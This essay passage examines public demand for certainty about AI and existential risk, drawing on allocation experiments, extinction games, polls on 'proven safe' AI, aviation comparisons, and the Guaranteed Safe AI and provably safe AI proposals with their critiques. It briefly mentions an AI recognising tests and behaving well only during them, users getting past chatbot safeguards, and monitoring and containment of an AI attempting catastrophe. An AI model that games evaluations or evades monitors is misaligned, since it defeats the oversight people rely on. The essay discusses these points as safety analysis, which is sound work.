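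The chance of surviving every risk is the product of the chances of surviving each one. To find the best plan, the director therefore divides the current chance of surviving each risk by the number of percentage points the full budget would add to it. The first dollars should go to the risk with the lowest ratio. Suppose there are only two risks. Humanity has a 10% chance of surviving one, which the full budget would raise to 30%, and a 60% chance of surviving the other, which it would raise to 90%. The ratios are 0.5 and 2, so all the money should go to the deadlier risk. That gives an 18% chance of surviving both, while an even split gives 15%. Spending everything on the milder risk gives only 9%, even though it adds 30 percentage points to the chance of surviving that risk, compared with 20 for the deadlier one.

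Participants spread the money too evenly. Elga and colleagues measured how evenly it was split using entropy, which is zero when one risk gets everything and about 1.10 when all three get equal shares. The best plans had an average entropy of 0.83, compared with 1.03 for the participants' plans. For example, a split of $68 million, $22 million and $10 million has an entropy of about 0.83, while a split of $51 million, $25 million and $24 million has an entropy of about 1.03.

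The gap may overstate how evenly any one person spent, because the comparison appears to use the average split for each problem. If three people each spent everything on a different risk, their average would be an even split.

Participants also gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive, and averaging cannot explain this error. The researchers fitted a simple formula to both the participants' plans and the best plans. In this formula, spending on a risk depends separately on the current chance of surviving it and on how much money would help. Participants gave the effect of money about four fifths of the weight it had in the best plans, but they gave the chance of survival only about a quarter, even though money mattered most where that chance was lowest.

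Changing the wording did not bring people's spending closer to the best plan. The original version described how much spending would reduce the probability of each disaster. In a second version, 797 people read how much it would raise the probability of avoiding each disaster. In a third, another 492 people also saw the factor by which the full budget would multiply their chance of survival, which left them little arithmetic to do. The correlation between average spending and the best plan fell from 0.74 in the original to 0.52 in both new versions. The multiplying factor also seems to have confused people, since 59% failed the attention check in that version, compared with about a third in the others.

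Elga and colleagues report that average allocations did not differ at all between versions, but one of their tests could not have found a difference, because three shares that add up to 100% always average a third. A further analysis that allowed for this also found no significant effect of wording.

The experiment did not test whether people place extra value on eliminating a risk entirely, because the researchers chose the numbers so that even the full budget could never do so. Overspending on the milder dangers could reflect a wish to eliminate them, but it could also reflect a belief that it is prudent to give every cause a fair share. Earlier research has found the same habit in people choosing pension investments.

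The risks in these problems were also extreme. In one example, which a reader of Elga's online post worked through, the three disasters had probabilities of 98%, 91% and 57%, and humanity's chance of surviving all three was below 0.1% before any spending. People might reason differently about a 5% risk.

Elga and colleagues suggest a remedy they did not test. Decision makers could choose between complete spending plans, each labelled with its effect on total existential risk, instead of comparing separate projects. These labels might also weaken zero-risk bias.

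### Games that can end in extinction

People who answer surveys about human extinction have nothing at stake, so some researchers have built games in which players can permanently lose real money. In *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk*, the game lasts 100 rounds, each with a 2.5%, 5% or 10% risk of "extinction". A player who goes extinct loses the whole bonus and cannot earn any more. Before each round, players can spend some of their earnings on safety, and each £0.02 halves the risk for that round.

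Players spent too much against the small risks and too little against the larger ones. They also failed to adjust their spending properly as the game went on, and they went extinct more often than they would have with the best strategy.

Players seem drawn to near-zero risk, since they paid more than the reduction was worth to lower a risk that was already only 2.5%. Tversky and Kahneman's weighting curve also suggests this pattern, though it is unreliable at such low probabilities. Under the curve, each percentage point removed by halving a 2.5% risk counts as about 2.1 points, compared with about 1.2 for halving a 10% risk.

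Players underspent against the 10% risk, but the curve would make them overspend there too, since those percentage points also count for more than one each. A simpler explanation that fits both errors is that players spent roughly the same amount whatever the risk.

Suppose a player has £4 at stake, counting the bonus so far and the earnings still to come. Paying £0.02 to halve a risk saves more than it costs, on average, whenever the risk is above 1%, so the best strategy is to keep paying until the risk falls below that level. The last column of the table shows what happens to a player who makes three payments every time.

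| Starting risk | Best number of payments | Risk left by the best strategy | Risk left by three payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 2 | 0.63% | 0.31% |
| 5% | 3 | 0.63% | 0.63% |
| 10% | 4 | 0.63% | 1.25% |

A player who always pays three times makes one payment too many against the smallest risk and one too few against the largest. The researchers found this pattern, which can arise without any special feeling about zero. Players could not buy certainty in this game, so there was no option for which they could have paid a certainty premium. Repeatedly halving a 2.5% risk lowers it to 1.25%, then 0.63%, then 0.31%, and so on, but never to zero.

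An earlier game did include a safe option. In *Introducing the Extinction Gambling Task* (Maier, Harris and colleagues, 2024), 157 people chose 100 times between two lotteries. The safe one paid a penny half the time and carried no risk of extinction. The risky one had a 5% chance of extinction and otherwise gave an even chance of ten pence or nothing. For 90 players, extinction only stopped further earnings, while for the other 67 it also wiped out everything they had already earned.

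Players who could keep their earnings were too cautious. Their best strategy was to play safe for 56 rounds, while they still had a lot of future income to protect, and then gamble until the end. With that strategy, 10% of players would survive all 100 rounds, but 23% survived. Among players who stood to lose everything, 67% would have survived with the best strategy and 57% did, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

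If players were strongly drawn to zero risk for its own sake, both groups should have been too cautious, but only the players who stood to lose less from extinction were. Ordinary dislike of risk could explain their caution. With just 67 people in the harsher version, though, a modest attraction to zero could have gone unnoticed. The game also offered no partial reduction, such as a lottery with a 2% risk, so it cannot show whether players valued going from 5% to zero more than the size of the reduction justified.

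A later paper on the same task, *Decision making under extinction risk*, covers three experiments. Players' strategies were fairly sensible overall, but they chased losses, paid too little attention to the future earnings they would lose to extinction, and responded too weakly to the size of the stakes. The last of these failings would lead people to spend the same sum on a small risk as on a large one.

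All these games use pennies to represent human lives. They can show how people handle an irreversible loss, but not what people would sacrifice to protect humanity.

### What people would pay for a larger cut

No survey seems to have asked people what they would pay to lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point, by two, and all the way to zero. The closest survey is about pandemics. In *Willingness to pay for health gains from an international integrated early warning*, Perry-Duxbury, Himmler and colleagues (2022) asked about 3,000 people in six European countries how much extra tax they would pay each month for a system to detect and contain outbreaks. The survey took place in early 2018, before Covid-19.

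Everyone first valued a system that would cut the risk of infection from 4% to 2%, where infection meant a year of worse health. Many then valued one that would cut the same risk from 4% to zero. Other questions described a much greater risk, which the system would cut from 60% to 20%, and in one version infection meant immediate death.

People offered somewhat more for larger reductions, but the increase was far from proportional. The average offers for these scenarios were all between about €17 and €24 a month. A cut of 40 percentage points is twenty times as large as a cut of two, yet people offered at most about one and a half times as much for it. Part of the reason may be that people can't afford more. At €17 for two points, a proportional payment for 40 points would be €340 a month, about an eighth of the average household's income before tax.

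Income can't explain the answers about the smaller risk, where a proportional payment would only have risen from about €17 to €34. The system that cut the risk from 4% to zero removed twice as many percentage points as the one that cut it to 2%, so if people put a premium on certainty, they should have offered more than twice as much for eliminating the risk. They offered less than twice as much, so any premium was too small to make up for their weak response to the size of the reduction.

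The parents in the insect-spray study, by contrast, offered 3.4 times as much money for a reduction only one and a half times as large. One possible reason is that the pandemic survey asked everyone about the partial cut first, so people may have settled on a sum and then adjusted it only a little. Another is that parents know what a safe product in their own kitchen would be like, whereas a tax-funded warning system is remote and people may doubt that it could prevent every infection. An AI treaty or a mathematical proof of safety is more like the warning system, because it is also remote and people may doubt that it would work completely. The danger it addresses is also less familiar than poisoning or disease.

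## What does the public want when it asks for proof that AI is safe?

Polls about AI seem to show a stronger demand for certainty than the pandemic survey did. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64% of American adults want no superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or want none at all. The institute is a nonprofit that also organised an open letter calling for a ban on superintelligence. The 64% shows a demand for certainty only if respondents took "proven" literally, to mean that no risk remains. People also call medicines and aircraft proven, though both occasionally kill people.

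### The answers behind the 64%

*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (Bryson Gillette, 2025) reports an online survey of 2,000 adults, conducted for the institute between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents read descriptions of two technologies and then said how each should be developed. "Expert-level AI" works on its own as well as skilled human experts do, while "superhuman AI" far exceeds the best humans at almost every cognitive task, so it is much the same as superintelligence.

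| Answer | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 17% | 30% |
| Only after confirming it can be controlled and made safe | 40% | 34% |
| Answers the pollsters class as ambiguous | 22% | 16% |
| Through normal business processes, or as quickly as possible | 17% | 16% |

None of the answers Bryson Gillette describes states a residual risk. Someone who would accept a one-in-a-million chance of disaster could have chosen "only after confirming", and so could someone who would accept no chance at all.

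The 64% is the sum of the first two answers for superhuman AI, which Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports separately. The 30% who said "never" set no condition that proof could meet. Only 34% made their permission depend on evidence of safety, and the answer they chose is milder than the headline, because confirming that a technology can be made safe is easier than proving that it is safe.

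The wording then changed as the result spread. The institute's summary uses "proven safe" in one place and "scientific agreement" that AI is safe in another, while Fortune (2025) reported that Americans want it to be "provably safe". A mathematician, a regulator and a panel of scientists would each interpret those phrases differently.

The institute's other headline, that only 5% support the status quo of fast, unregulated development, also depends on interpretation. The 5% are those who chose "as quickly as possible", but someone content with how companies work now might just as well have chosen "normal business processes". Together, the two answers drew 16% for superhuman AI. In a press release, Future of Life Institute president Max Tegmark says that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That figure counts as opponents everyone who was undecided or chose "normal business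 processes".

### Zero risk, a tolerable risk or a trusted verdict

"Proven safe" could mean that AI has no chance of causing a catastrophe, that the chance is below a stated limit, or that experts whom people trust have examined the technology and approved it. An AI system with a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe would fail a demand for zero risk but satisfy almost any numerical limit. Expert approval would depend on which experts examined it.

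The 30% of respondents who said superhuman AI should never be developed are the most likely to want zero risk, but they may have had reasons that have little to do with probability. About 65% of all respondents said that the replacement of human decision-making was a good reason not to build it, about the same share as for the concentration of power (65%) and human extinction (66%). Someone who objects to machines making decisions for humans would object even if the machines were perfectly reliable. About 23% called possible extinction a *bad* reason not to develop the technology. Some of them may doubt that it could happen, but others probably misread the double negative.

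The answers about regulation show support for tolerating some risk. The poll found 73% in favour of slow, heavily regulated development, and about as many in favour of treating AI like pharmaceuticals, with extensive testing before release. Drug regulators approve medicines with known and sometimes fatal side effects when the benefits are large enough, so anyone who took the comparison seriously was accepting some risk, though it is unclear how many respondents were thinking of side effects. Specialists also use the word "safe" in a sense that allows for some risk. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* defines it as freedom from "unacceptable risk" of harm, because complex technologies are rarely completely safe.

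The poll best supports the idea that the public wants a verdict from a source it trusts. When Bryson Gillette asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, respondents put international scientific organisations first and national regulators close behind. About half favoured scientific organisations of some kind. The open letter would similarly keep the ban until there was "broad scientific consensus" that the work could be done safely, along with strong public support. In Australia, research by Melbourne Business School found that 80% of people expect government and existing regulators to oversee AI. But one American in five told Bryson Gillette that they trust nobody for guidance on AI safety, so no verdict would reassure them.

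This evidence is one-sided, however. The American poll covered whom people trust but not how much risk they would accept, so it could hardly have shown support for a numerical limit. An Australian survey did include a standard based on a number.

### Aviation safety and the figure of 4,000

In *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, the psychologist Michael Noetel (2026) reports that 94% of 933 Australians in a University of Queensland survey expect AI systems to meet or exceed the safety standards of commercial aviation. Noetel puts the risk of dying on a commercial flight at one in 30 million, or about 150 deaths a year worldwide. He calls current AI development at least 4,000 times riskier, and 30,000 times riskier based on AI experts' estimates.

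Noetel's article does not show how its two figures were calculated, but forecasts from a 2022 tournament closely reproduce both. In a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, Rose Hadshar gives the median forecasts of 88 superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-range questions, and of about 30 AI experts. The superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. That includes a 0.38% chance of extinction, which leaves 1.75% for lesser catastrophes. The AI experts gave a 12% chance of catastrophe, including a 3% chance of extinction, which leaves 9% for lesser catastrophes.

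Suppose extinction kills all 8.1 billion people now alive, a lesser catastrophe kills exactly a tenth of them, and the expected deaths are spread evenly over 75 years.

| Step | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths from extinction | 31 million | 243 million |
| Expected deaths from lesser catastrophes | 14 million | 73 million |
| Expected deaths per year | 600,000 | 4.2 million |
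| Multiple of 150 aviation deaths | 4,000 | 28,000 |

Noetel also compares the danger to five Dreamliners crashing every day. He probably assumed 330 people on each plane, which comes to about 600,000 deaths a year.

The result depends almost entirely on the forecasts. In the tournament, the fifth of superforecasters who best predicted other participants' forecasts gave lower estimates, which reduce the multiple to about 1,900. In a newer survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Even if such a catastrophe killed no more than a tenth of humanity, those forecasts imply multiples of about 1,400 and 7,200.

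The word "current" is harder to defend. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament expected nearly all the danger to come later in the century. Superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% and the chance of extinction at 0.0001%. Spreading those risks over five years gives about 18,000 expected deaths a year, or roughly 120 times the toll of aviation. The 4,000 figure is an average over a lifetime of increasingly capable AI, so it is a poor guide to the risk from the systems that Australians used in 2025.

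Even so, the conclusion that AI falls short of the aviation standard still holds. The lowest extinction estimate that Hadshar lists, 0.0005% by 2120, implies an expected death toll nearly three times that of aviation. To reject the comparison, a sceptic would have to put the risk lower still or deny that expected deaths are the right measure.

Aviation's standard is strict but allows some risk. If 94% of people would be satisfied with it, most of the public isn't demanding literal certainty. However, "meet or exceed" includes both people who would accept aviation's record and people who want something better, possibly perfection. Also, few respondents can have known the figure of one in 30 million. Many may simply have thought of aviation as an industry in which somebody competent investigates every crash, which would make their answer further evidence that people want a verdict they can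 trust.

Answers to other questions in the same survey suggest that people have no fixed limit in mind. Half of the respondents would refuse even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years. Unless very many of the rest were unsure, a large minority would accept that risk while also expecting AI to be as safe as aviation. Yet a 1% chance of losing a tenth of humanity this century means about 700 times as many expected deaths a year as aviation causes. People seem to accept more risk when they can see the benefit, as they do with medicines. Those who refuse a 1% risk are also not necessarily insisting on zero, since they might accept 0.01%.

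The survey also found that 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. So a partial reduction can win broad support, at least when it only requires a delay. Asking also about a cut from 4.5% to zero would have tested directly for a certainty premium, because both cuts are 4.5 percentage points.

### How much safer than a human driver?

Research on self-driving cars comes closer to measuring what people demand of a machine, because one study let people choose perfect safety. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked a representative sample of Americans how safe a ride-hailing car would have to be before they would ride in it. The 1,745 people who gave complete answers used a slider that ran from 0% (as many accidents as the average driver has) to 100% (no accidents). Half were asked about a self-driving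 car and half about a human driver whose company published safety data.

Only 11% said they would ride in a self-driving car that avoided 10% of accidents. The great majority therefore wanted a large safety margin, but far fewer demanded perfection. A car that avoided 90% of accidents would still crash a tenth as often as the average driver. Yet the statistical model that Shariff and colleagues fitted to the answers implies that a 45-year-old white man without a college education would have had roughly a four in five chance of accepting such a car, provided he rated his own driving as less safe than the car.

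Much of the demand comes from people overrating their own driving. The median respondent thought that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. To that person, a self-driving car that avoids only 10% of accidents would seem about 2.6 times as dangerous as driving themselves, with 90 accidents for every 34 of theirs. Refusing to ride in it is reasonable given that belief, but the belief is mistaken. Shariff and colleagues tried to correct people's self-ratings in a later experiment and report that the bias was hard to overcome.

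People also hold machines to a higher standard than they hold other humans, a tendency known as algorithm aversion. Among respondents who rated their own driving below the 90% level, the odds of accepting a driver who reached that level were about twice as high if the driver was human. At the 10% level there was no clear difference. Because the extra strictness towards machines appears near the top of the scale, it is the closest the study comes to finding a demand for zero risk. But like other intolerance of machine error, it is a preference about who is driving.

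Newer work also points to trust. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) cites an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which being as safe as human drivers was far from enough for self-driving cars to win acceptance. It also notes that researchers constantly ask how risky people find self-driving cars but seldom ask how risky they find the human drivers around them, which may make the public look more demanding than it is. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) sorted 5,255 Americans into four groups by their views on the risks of AI. The groups more worried about AI also saw ordinary driving hazards as more serious. But whether people thought AI would drive better or worse than humans depended on how much they trusted AI, not on how worried they were.

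People's flattering ratings of their own skill are irrelevant to AI catastrophe, since nobody refuses superhuman AI because they think they could run the world's laboratories more safely themselves. But distrust of machines and of the companies that make them still matters. Noetel reports that only 23% of Australians trust technology companies to ensure that AI is safe, and that nine in ten say measures such as mandatory testing and independent audits would increase their trust. A developer who announced a lower risk figure without any outside check might therefore persuade very few people.

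### Setting a limit and showing that AI meets it

The aviation standard can be converted into a limit on the risk of AI catastrophe. If AI may cause no more than 150 expected deaths a year among 8.1 billion people, the chance of extinction must stay below about one in 54 million a year, or 1.4 in a million by 2100, even if AI kills nobody in any other way. A 1% limit by 2100, the level that half of the Australians refused, is about 7,000 times looser. Both limits are far below the median threshold of 30% in Coleman and colleagues' American sample, but people can forbid a company from imposing a risk without making that risk society's top priority.

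The Centre for Future Generations compared nuclear energy, aviation, pharmaceuticals and food, and found that government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk by weighing a technology's benefits against its harms. AI has less to build on. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that most risk management standards for AI predate today's general-purpose systems and were written for narrow ones.

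Showing that AI meets such a limit is harder than choosing it. Aviation's figure comes from counting deaths over billions of passenger journeys. If a run of trials has no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below roughly three divided by the number of trials. By this rule, it would take about 160 million years without an extinction to show that the yearly risk of extinction is below one in 54 million.

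The evidence therefore has to be indirect. One option is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear power and aviation already rely on safety cases, but *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) found little clarity about what one would look like for the most capable AI. The argument might divide a catastrophe into steps that engineers can test. Suppose a system has a one-in-100 chance each year of attempting something catastrophic, monitoring has a one-in-100 chance of missing the attempt, and containment then has a one-in-100 chance of failing. About 300 trials without a failure could support each of the last two figures, if the trials resembled real conditions. If the steps are independent, the overall risk is one in a million a year, which is low but still 54 times too high.

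When a risk estimate is very small, the chance that it is wrong can matter more than the estimate itself. A 1 in 1,000 chance that the true yearly risk is 1% would alone add a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000, over 500 times the limit.

Expert judgement can fill some of the gap. UQ News' *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) describes a survey of 272 specialists by the University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech, a research group. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, they estimated the probability of catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 with practical safeguards in place. This is a residual risk, so it is the right quantity to compare with a limit. But the experts' and superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk in the 2022 tournament differed eightfold. Disagreement that wide hardly matters while every estimate is far above the limit, but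 it would matter a great deal for a system near the limit, which one group would pass and the other would fail. Few voters could settle that dispute themselves, so even people who would be satisfied by a number would have to decide which group to believe.

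## What would a mathematical guarantee of AI safety cover?

A mathematical proof can cover every case at once, so it seems to avoid the need for millions of years of trials. For example, we can prove that the sum of two odd numbers is always even without testing any pairs. Testing an AI system gives no such assurance. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) points out that testers evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. A more capable system might recognise a test and behave well only during it.

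### A tank, a rule and a proof

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a framework with three parts. A safety specification defines mathematically which outcomes are acceptable. A world model describes what the AI's actions could cause. A verifier checks that the AI meets the specification in every situation the world model allows, and produces a certificate that outsiders can audit. The strictest form of this check is traditional formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets a written specification.

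Suppose an AI runs the pump that feeds gas into a tank, and the tank may burst at 10 bar. The specification is that the pressure always stays below 10 bar. The world model makes four assumptions:

- The system reads a gauge once a second, and the reading is within 0.2 bar of the true pressure.
- The pump adds at most 0.3 bar a second.
- The pump stops within one second of an order to stop.
- The pressure never rises while the pump is off.

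Engineers add a simple gatekeeper, which keeps the pump off whenever the gauge reads more than 9 bar. When the gauge reads 9 or less, the true pressure is at most 9.2 bar, so one second later it is at most 9.5. If the gauge then reads more than 9, the gatekeeper signals the pump to stop. The pump can add another 0.3 bar before it does, which brings the pressure to at most 9.8 bar. The pressure cannot rise again until the gauge is back at 9 or below, and then the same reasoning applies. A tank that starts with the gauge at 9 or below therefore never reaches 10 bar.

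The proof holds for any AI, even an enormous neural network that nobody understands or one that tries to burst the tank, because the gatekeeper overrules the AI.

The assumptions don't have to be exact, either. If the pump actually adds 0.2 bar a second, the conclusion still holds. But if a worn part lets it add 0.5 bar a second, the pressure could reach 10.2 bar. The proof would still be valid, but it wouldn't apply to this tank because its assumption about the pump would be false.

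A mathematical guarantee can be weaker than a proof that failure is impossible. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, with a proof short enough for people to read and check. At levels 6 and 7, the verifier runs a calculation that would cover every possible input if it ran forever. At level 8, which they consider the minimum for strong guarantees, it also calculates how much remains uncovered when it stops. Level 9 is a proven upper bound on the probability of failure. A proof that failure is impossible is the special case where that bound is zero, and it holds only "relative to the world model".

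Suppose the tank's gauge has at most a one-in-a-million chance of sticking in any hour. Over the 8,760 hours of a year, the chance that it sticks is at most 0.88%, so a verifier could certify that the tank has at most a 0.88% chance of reaching 10 bar that year. This is an ordinary residual risk, which a buyer could compare with that of any other safeguard.

The world model may also be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the chance of an error is at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps justifies a confidence of (1 − ε)^n. With a one-in-10,000 chance of error each day, that confidence falls from 96% over one year to 69% over ten.

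They therefore suggest certifying a system for a limited period, after which it must pass again or shut down. They also want monitors that look for signs that the world model is wrong and hand control to a trusted backup. The tank's monitor could cut the power if the pressure rose by more than the model allows. Without such a monitor, renewing the certificate every day would achieve little, because a verifier using the same wrong model would repeat the same mistake.

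### Is proof the only path?

Max Tegmark, whose institute commissioned the American poll on "proven safe" AI, made a much bolder case for proof two years earlier. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) call proof the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

Under their plan, AI would write ordinary code together with a proof that the code meets its specification, and chips would not run powerful programs without such a proof. They imagine terrorists who want to design a virus with AI and spread it with drones. The design software, the chips, the DNA synthesis machine and the drones would each require a proof of safety, so the terrorists would have to get past all of them.

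Tegmark and Omohundro base their argument that only provable safety will suffice on Gödel's completeness theorem, according to which any statement that is true in every situation consistent with a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They conclude that, because computers have a finite number of states, if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. They add that a powerful AI may find that way and that a malicious one will use it.

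This works for a computer program whose description settles every step, but less well for the physical world. Suppose the tank's engineers know only that the pump adds at most 1 bar a second. They can no longer prove that the tank is safe, because by their figures the pressure could reach 11.2 bar. Yet if the pump really adds at most 0.3 bar a second, the tank is as safe as before. If no proof exists, the property fails in some world that fits the description, but that world need not be ours. The theorem also sets no limit on how long a proof might be and doesn't guarantee that anyone could find it.

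Tegmark and Omohundro also move between two claims. The first is that proof is "the only path which guarantees safe controlled AGI", which is close to true by definition if a guarantee means a proof. The second is that proof is probably the only way to avoid existential risk. That is true only if every approach without a proof leaves a flaw that some AI finds and turns into a catastrophe. Someone who would accept a 0.1% risk could agree with the first claim and reject the second. Readers who strongly prefer certainty may not notice the difference, because they already see anything short of a guarantee as failure. The 2024 framework, which both men co-wrote, says more modestly that guaranteed safe AI "may not be the only route" to quantitative guarantees.

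One objection to provable safety is that nobody knows how to write "don't harm humans" as a formula. Tegmark and Omohundro reply that it can still achieve a great deal with harms that are easy to specify, such as someone getting into a computer without valid credentials. That is a good reason to start, and preventing break-ins could stop thieves from stealing a dangerous AI. But the first guarantees would cover break-ins, and the specification that matters most for preventing extinction would still be unwritten.

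They have a better answer to the worry that proofs about advanced AI would be too complicated for people to find or follow. An AI can find the proofs, and nobody has to trust it, because checking a proof is far easier than discovering one. A program of about 300 lines can do the checking, and people can read all of it. Even a very deceptive AI can't get a false theorem past a sound checker. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) still has a human write the specification and an AI produce both the code and the proof.

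People must still decide what the proof should establish. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) presents this as an advantage, because people check the short, readable specification while a machine checks the long proof. But a proof checker can't tell whether the specification is the right one, so a system that meets a wrong specification will still receive a valid certificate.

### When the proof is right and the premises are wrong

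Suppose we had a flawless proof that a powerful AI would never cause a catastrophe, but there was a 5% chance that the world model omitted something important, a 5% chance that the specification missed a harm, and a 10% chance that somebody built a dangerous system outside the scheme. In the tank example, the worn pump would be an omission from the world model. An AI that kept the pressure down by venting toxic gas into the street would meet a specification that covers only pressure. The certificate would not make an uncertified tank next door any safer.

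If the three premises are independent, the chance that they all hold is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 81%, so the chance that at least one fails is about 19%. That chance could be as low as 10% if the failures tend to occur together, and it is 20% if no two ever occur together.

A premise can fail without doing much damage, so the 19% is not the chance of catastrophe. The world model might omit something that never matters, or people might shut down the uncertified system in time. To estimate the chance of catastrophe, we also need probabilities that failed premises would lead to one, and these are just as invented as the first set.

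| What goes wrong | Chance | Chance that it then causes catastrophe | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world model omits something important | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| The specification misses a harm | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Someone builds a dangerous system outside the scheme | 10% | 25% | 2.5% |

Together these give a residual risk of about 3.5%. If the baseline risk was 10%, the scheme removes 6.5 percentage points, which would be an enormous achievement. Anyone who took the guarantee at face value would think it removed all 10. This is an example of pseudocertainty, because the guarantee rules out catastrophe only if its premises hold.

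By the table's figures, perfecting both the world model and the specification would lower the risk to 2.5%, while halving the chance of a dangerous system outside the scheme would lower it to 2.2%. A better proof would not lower the risk. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that technical solutions are not enough unless the whole world adopts them, and Tegmark and Omohundro call for global standards on what powerful hardware may run. A guarantee for the whole world would therefore need the same kind of enforcement as a ban.

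### Solving the problem or moving it

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, objects in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that with this framework "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". He thinks the hard part remains, which is showing that the world model matches the world. He would rather researchers spent their time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

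Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the framework, answers him and other critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Ammann argues that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that this one at least makes them explicit so other people can inspect them.

Replacing one safety question with another is worthwhile if the new question is easier to answer. Instead of asking whether an AI will ever burst the tank, we can now ask whether a pump ever adds more than 0.3 bar a second, which an engineer can investigate with a gauge. With a chatbot, asking whether some advice is harmful becomes asking how everyone who might read it would react, which is no easier. Ammann largely accepts this limit and recommends the approach for areas with solid science behind them, such as power grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots.

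Hatfield-Dodds also argues that AI models with billions of parameters are far too large to verify. Ammann mostly agrees, but says the framework doesn't try to verify them. As with the tank, the proof covers what the AI's outputs can do after they pass through a gatekeeper.

Andrew Dickson argued against these proposals in more detail in a 2024 essay, which Ammann quotes and answers point by point. Dickson objects that the guarantees would apply only to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. His example is the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Engineers had verified that bugs in the onboard software would not make the lander fail, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that a defective transistor wouldn't stop the computer.

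Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a claim that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true and useful even if nobody knows what the temperature will be. A model that allows for everything the real system might do, and perhaps more, is called a sound overapproximation. If the model is still wrong, a monitor can detect the error and switch to a backup.

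This is a good answer when engineers know what could go wrong and are unsure only by how much. It is weaker against dangers nobody has thought of. In the rowhammer attack, for example, a program rapidly changes the memory cells on either side of a protected one, and the electrical disturbance alters the cell in the middle. Engineers relying on a proof based on the circuit diagram would have wrongly concluded that this was impossible.

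People draw opposite lessons from the rowhammer attack. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites it as a reason to doubt that proofs hold for real machines. Omohundro, in the comments on *Provably Safe AI*, a 2024 post he wrote with Ben Goldhaber, sees it as a reason to include the physics of the chip in the proof. Both lessons are reasonable, but engineers could add the missing physics only after someone had discovered that it mattered. Omohundro's remedy would prevent a repeat of rowhammer, but it wouldn't reveal other physical effects that the proof leaves out.

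Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds both doubt that anyone could prove a DNA synthesis machine safe. Dickson argues that predicting whether a virus is dangerous would require simulating an entire human body at the molecular level, starting from detailed data about that body's condition. Hatfield-Dodds says the proposal would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

Ammann responds by proposing a narrower guarantee. To guarantee that a virus cannot infect people, scientists could check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it in. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, and it would not cover other dangers, such as a gene for making a toxin. Omohundro suggests a still simpler approach, in which a biosafety board would list the permitted DNA sequences and the proof would show only that the machine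 makes nothing else. This again moves the problem of deciding which sequences are safe, but to a board of experts who could judge them one at a time.

Dickson also expects any guarantees to cover only short periods. Ammann replies that this may be enough if there is a reliable backup, because the verifier only has to show that the backup could still take over after the next step or two. The tank's rule works this way, since it keeps enough margin to stop the pump and doesn't require predicting a year of pressures.

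Dickson also objects that a customer can't easily tell whether a machine matches the one described in the proof, with no hidden back door or manufacturing defect. Ammann answers that cryptography could tie a certificate to a particular system, but accepts that people would also need to trust the hardware. This is only a partial answer, because a cryptographic signature can't reveal a defect that was there when the machine left the factory.

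Dickson's broadest objection is that guarantees will not cover the worst dangers, and that AI capable of helping with the modelling will arrive too late. Ammann expects AI assistants to help people write models and specifications well before then. But Ammann limits the framework to AI that is too dangerous to deal with directly but not capable enough to discover and exploit new physics. A superintelligence might well exceed that limit.

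In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds complains that proponents talk about closed, well-understood domains when they argue that guarantees are feasible, but about dangerous general AI when they argue that guarantees are important. Ammann's best answer is that many narrow guarantees could add up, for example by protecting power grids, water supplies and software from rogue AI. These protections would be valuable because they would make attacks less likely to succeed, but they would not make catastrophe impossible.

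### Who promises certainty?

Dickson understood proponents to be promising failure rates of 0%. Ammann calls this a misunderstanding and writes that the approach "does not promise '100% safety'". Evidence supports both readings, because proponents have made different promises at different times.

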